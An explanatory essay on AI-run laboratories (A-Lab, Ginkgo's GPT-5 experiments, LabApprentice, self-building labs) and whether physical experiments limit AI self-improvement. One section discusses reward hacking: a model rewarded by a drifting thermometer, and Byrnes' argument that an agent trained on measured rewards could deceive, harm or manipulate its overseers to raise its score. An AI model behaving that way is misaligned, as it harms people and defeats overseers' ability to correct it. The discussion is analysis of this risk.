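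Eve, a robot scientist in Sweden, has some features of level 4. According to the Chalmers University news release *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), researchers updated Eve with language models, and it identified questions about baker's yeast, recommended experiments and evaluated the results. The researchers had chosen yeast and supplied the data on its genes and metabolism.

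Language models can easily design experiments, but the equipment must be able to carry them out. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which AI agents sent 607 procedures to an automated chemistry laboratory. Experts judged only 24.9 percent of them executable.

AI has advanced faster at interpreting experimental data. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a team studying immune cells reports that GPT-5 Pro drew conclusions from their data that they had missed despite their expertise. It also proposed follow-up experiments, which the team would have to perform.

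### The A-Lab and its "new" materials

The A-Lab at Berkeley makes inorganic powders. A model proposes a recipe by analogy with published recipes, and robots mix the ingredients, heat them and measure the product. If the recipe fails, another program uses the result to choose a better one. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that the laboratory tried 353 recipes in 17 days. They originally claimed to have made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as novel.

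The A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are spaced, so each structure produces a characteristic pattern. In Rietveld refinement, a person or program adjusts a model of the crystal until its predicted pattern fits the measured one.

The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop repeated the analysis and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Chemistry World (2024) reports that they judged the automated refinement to be at the level of a complete novice. They also objected that the predictions ignored compositional disorder, in which different elements randomly share the same positions in a crystal. Palgrave said that two thirds of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of known disordered compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, replied that a person could certainly do a better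 refinement, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The team later re-analysed the patterns by hand. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data, which left 40 successes among 57 targets. They confirmed 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

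AI systems have become much better at interpreting data since 2023, so the poor refinements are weak evidence of what they can do now. The four inconclusive compounds are a more lasting problem. Their patterns were too similar to those of known compounds for X-ray diffraction alone to identify them, which is Cariani's problem of missing features. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that a physical test is only as strong as the range of measurements in the loop. The A-Lab needed another kind of measurement, which people had not built into it.

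The robots also lacked some ordinary techniques, such as regrinding a sample between two rounds of heating. When Szymanski and colleagues reground some of the failed samples by hand and used higher temperatures, they made two more of the targets.

Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that by June 2026 the A-Lab was working at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. People still set the direction of the research. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from home. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

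### GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger series of experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes DNA with chemicals and an extract of broken-up bacteria, which builds the protein the DNA encodes. The test protein glows, so an instrument can measure how much a mixture has made.

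1. GPT-5 designs a plate of 384 small wells, with 78 mixtures in four copies each. The rest of the wells are for controls and for protein samples of known concentration.
2. A program rejects any design that the equipment cannot run.
3. Robots fill the wells, keep the plate warm, usually for 20 hours, and measure the glow.
4. GPT-5 receives the results, writes a notebook entry and designs the next plates.

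Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 of these plates, with nearly 30,000 different mixtures. Only two plates had fundamental design errors. In one, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well. This is a far better record than 24.9 percent, and the restricted format probably explains much of the difference. GPT-5 only had to choose what went into the wells, because Ginkgo's staff had written all the robots' procedures. The team also requested twice as many designs as it needed, since some failed the automatic check.

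Smith and colleagues write that people were mainly needed to prepare, load and unload supplies. These tasks involved a lot of work. Staff grew the bacteria, broke them open to make the extract, and purified the protein for the standards. Another company produced the DNA in bulk. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional ingredients, and staff bought the ones they could find, but most of the enzymes on the list were not for sale. When GPT-5's notebook entries showed very different results for copies of the same mixture, staff tested the stock solutions by hand and changed several of them.

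The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the best published recipe's $698, and produced 27 percent more protein per litre. GPT-5 accounts for only part of the improvement. The published mixture cost $1,676 a litre and the new one about $1,283. Ingredients other than extract and DNA made up only about $144 of the older price, so at least $249 of the $393 saving must have come from using less extract and DNA, and the laboratory's standard procedure fixed the amounts of both. GPT-5 contributed by finding mixtures that made more protein with less of these expensive ingredients.

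Even that contribution is hard to isolate. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but the staff had improved the extract and the DNA just before it. They had also given GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the paper describing the published recipe. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people prepared by hand, where the mixture made 3.04 grams per litre. In the robots' plates it made 0.29 grams per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it.

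### Counting requests for help

Few laboratories publish counts of human help, but Xu and colleagues do. Their system, LabApprentice, uses the model Claude Opus 5.5 to control one robot arm at an ordinary bench, with instruments designed for people. For example, it sets a hot plate by turning the knob while a camera monitors the display. Over 18 runs of five tasks, it asked the operator for help 42 times.

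| Request | Number |
|---|---|
| Connect, disconnect or move a cable | 16 |
| Check the bench or a measurement | 11 |
| Clean up, empty or refill something | 8 |
| Clear a stop or a fault | 3 |
| Give permission for an unusual step | 3 |
| Place a container | 1 |

Seven runs needed no requests. Waiting for the operator took about 12 percent of the total time. These figures leave out the operator's work between runs, such as setting up the bench and correcting the system's notes.

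LabApprentice improves without any change to the model by saving programs, instructions and measurements after each run for use in later ones. While dividing water between two dishes, it found that about 0.8 grams still arrived after it had stopped pouring, so it saved a rule to stop that much earlier. It made three requests in each of the first two runs of this task and none in the fifth. In the calibration task, the operator still had to change cables four times in each run that used the saved programs, because the researchers had given the operator that job.

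*MatHarness* (2026), a paper on computational materials science, proposes counting these two kinds of help separately. If H_cap is the help needed once to give a system some ability, and H_run the help needed every time, then the average over n runs is

H_cap / n + H_run.

If an experiment needs 40 one-time human interventions and four more per run, the first run takes 44, while the average over 20 runs is six. More runs can't bring the average below four. To do that, people would have to change the equipment, perhaps by replacing the cables with an electronic switch.

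The calibration task also shows which part of calibration a machine can take over. LabApprentice had to measure how well liquids and gels in a dish conduct electricity, but its instrument gives only a resistance R. The conversion is

conductivity = K / R,

where K depends on the dish and its electrodes. To find K, the agent measured a salt solution with a known conductivity of 0.001 siemens per centimetre and multiplied that value by the resistance. A dish that gives about 1,010 ohms has a K of about 1.01, so a gel with a resistance of 142.3 ohms in the same dish has a conductivity of 1.01/142.3, or 0.0071. The agent wrote the program and did the arithmetic, but its result was only as good as the value of the solution that the operator poured in.

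A more ambitious project tries to automate the building of the laboratory itself. In *Self-Building Labs* by Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), GPT-6 Astra builds a simulated copy of a laboratory from photographs and technical information, practises robot movements in it, and then refines them on real equipment. When a device lacked a holder for some vials, the system designed one, printed it in plastic and had a robot arm install it. It also ran an experiment that made tiny light-emitting crystals, sending 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot. People had first mixed the stock solutions, pipetted them into a plate and approved the plan. Two of the system's AI agents sometimes disagreed and kept exchanging messages until a person settled the disagreement.

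### Faults that nobody notices

A laboratory can do more harm by carrying on after something breaks than by stopping and losing time. A standard liquid-handling robot executes its commands without checking that they make sense for the experiment, and its log may not show that a step failed. *AEGIS* (2026) warns that such a failure produces corrupted data instead of an error message. Software then uses the data to design further experiments, which spreads the mistake.

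Bai and colleagues encountered the same problem with devices that failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell success from failure. It needed another source of information, such as a force sensor that registers when a plate touches the side of its slot. On another platform, a person had to help determine how far to lower a needle, because the depth was not visible in the camera images.

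Systems handle known faults well enough, but *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes robust recovery as still immature. The laboratory software in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) calls for a person whenever the same unexpected fault occurs twice in a row. A technician must then certify on site that the robot's work area is ready.

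Remote control can reduce people's need to be on site. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), people used a robot arm remotely to finish an interrupted transfer, replace a missing holder and pick up a fallen vial. All three problems were within the arm's reach, but someone would still have to visit if a motor in the arm itself broke.

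### The era of experience

LabApprentice learned its pouring rule from a balance, without needing a person to demonstrate it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue that AI systems should learn mostly in this way. They write that models trained on human data will struggle to go beyond what people already know, and propose agents that act over long periods, observe the results and learn from rewards measured in the world.

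They mainly criticise reward by "human prejudgement", where a person rates an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. For example, a judge might approve a cake recipe by reading it, whereas a grounded reward would depend on how the cake tasted. An agent that helps someone get fitter could learn from heart rate, sleep and steps. People would still choose the goal, and their feedback could adjust how the agent combines these measurements.

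In the terms used for self-training, this replaces a weak signal with a stronger one. It also makes instruments more important, because the reward now depends on their readings. If the ward model earned its reward from lower temperatures, it would be rewarded when a thermometer drifted downwards, even if no patient's temperature had fallen. With a perfect thermometer, it would still be rewarded for giving every patient paracetamol, which lowers a fever without curing the infection.

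AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes develops this kind of objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that an agent trained on such rewards would have no reason to avoid deceiving or harming people when that raised its score. He adds that letting users correct the reward would not solve this, since the agent could learn to manipulate them too. Silver and Sutton expect that people could notice a badly chosen reward and gradually correct it. That seems reasonable while people can see and understand what the agent is doing, but Byrnes doubts that they will continue to be able to.

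Physical experiments also provide much less feedback than computer games. Xu and colleagues point out that a final measurement may show that a procedure failed but not which step went wrong, and that every attempt uses time and materials. They therefore checked each step with a balance, camera or other instrument, which requires more sensors for the same experiment.

### Would physical experiments slow self-improvement?

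Silver and Sutton think the need for physical experience may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. Even if AI designs a drug, the trials take time. AI systems can improve at mathematics and software without physical trials, so this need would mainly slow progress in chips, robots and knowledge of the physical world.

LabApprentice's longest run, which made two samples of an electrically conducting gel, shows how such a limit works.

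| Part of the run | Minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning and the arm's movements | 88 | 37% |
| Heating and stirring | 121 | 50% |
| Waiting for the operator | 21 | 9% |
| Instrument readings and other tools | 10 | 4% |

If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use for computers. With p = 0.37, a model and arm ten times as fast would speed up the run by a factor of 1.5. If they were infinitely fast, the factor would be only 1.6, because the gel would still need two hours of heating.

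A hundred benches could make a hundred pairs of gels in the same four hours. Parallel laboratories therefore help when experiments are independent, but less when each depends on the result of the last. Ginkgo's six rounds had to run in sequence, each with 20 hours of warming, so they needed at least five days. They took six months. The chemistry accounted for about 3 percent of that time. The rest had other causes, including the laboratory's capacity and the changes people made between rounds, so better organisation and more robots could have shortened the project considerably.

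In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that cells grow at their own pace and that some experiments have to wait for others. But he thinks powerful AI could find ways round many of these limits, and estimates that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They stress that organisations change slowly and that people learn much of what matters about a technology only by using it in the real world, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

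Better selection of experiments saves time. The A-Lab recorded which pairs of ingredients reacted and what they formed, so it could skip recipes whose outcomes were already known. According to Szymanski and colleagues, this can eliminate up to 80 percent of the possible recipes. Simulation can replace other trials. Bai and colleagues calibrated a model of liquid flowing through tubes and tested it on 12 new cases lasting 5 to 10 minutes. Its predictions were off by less than 1.4 seconds. But some simulation errors show up only in experiments. The A-Lab failed to make three of its targets, probably because calculations had wrongly predicted that they would be stable.

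AI reasoning is less able to overcome limits on physical supplies. Jason Kelly, who heads Ginkgo, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* that automation could bring ten times as much data per dollar, with reagents making up 90 percent of the cost. His company sells autonomous laboratories, so this is partly a sales forecast. If he is right, making everything else free at that point would reduce the cost by only another 10 percent, and further savings would have to come from cheaper reagents or smaller experiments.

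Hardware for AI is slower still, since a new chip factory usually takes years to build. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), estimate that once AI and robots can do all the physical work in factories, including repairs, the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year with existing technology. A laboratory that needs a person to move a cable is well short of that point. In the meantime, human workers directed by AI could do such jobs, and Davidson and Hadshar think this alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

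These estimates differ partly because Amodei is forecasting discoveries in biology, Narayanan and Kapoor the spread of technology through society, and Davidson and Hadshar industrial growth. Judging by the laboratories, physical experiments will probably slow some kinds of improvement without stopping them. At present, setting up equipment and keeping it supplied seem to take at least as much time as waiting for natural processes.

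### Using other people's instruments

An AI system can get new measurements without building a laboratory, by using existing cameras, downloading satellite images or ordering experiments from a laboratory like Ginkgo's. GPT-5 ran thousands of reactions by sending files that described what should go into each well.

With this kind of access, an AI system doesn't need to build instruments, but it still relies on the people who maintain them. If Ginkgo's staff stopped coming to work, the experiments would end once an essential reagent ran out. A satellite could continue for much longer, but people on the ground still have to control it, receive its data and correct for the ageing of its sensors. They do this partly by photographing deserts whose brightness hardly changes. Without such checks, a system that used the images might mistake sensor drift for a change in the Earth.

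Robots could take over more of this maintenance, but they need maintenance themselves. The plastic vial holder came from a commercial printer, and people had built and installed the robot arm that put it in place. Bai and colleagues think self-building laboratories would be most useful where engineers cannot go, such as contaminated sites or space. A laboratory in space would have to develop new abilities from what was already on board, and its spare parts would limit how long it could run without people.
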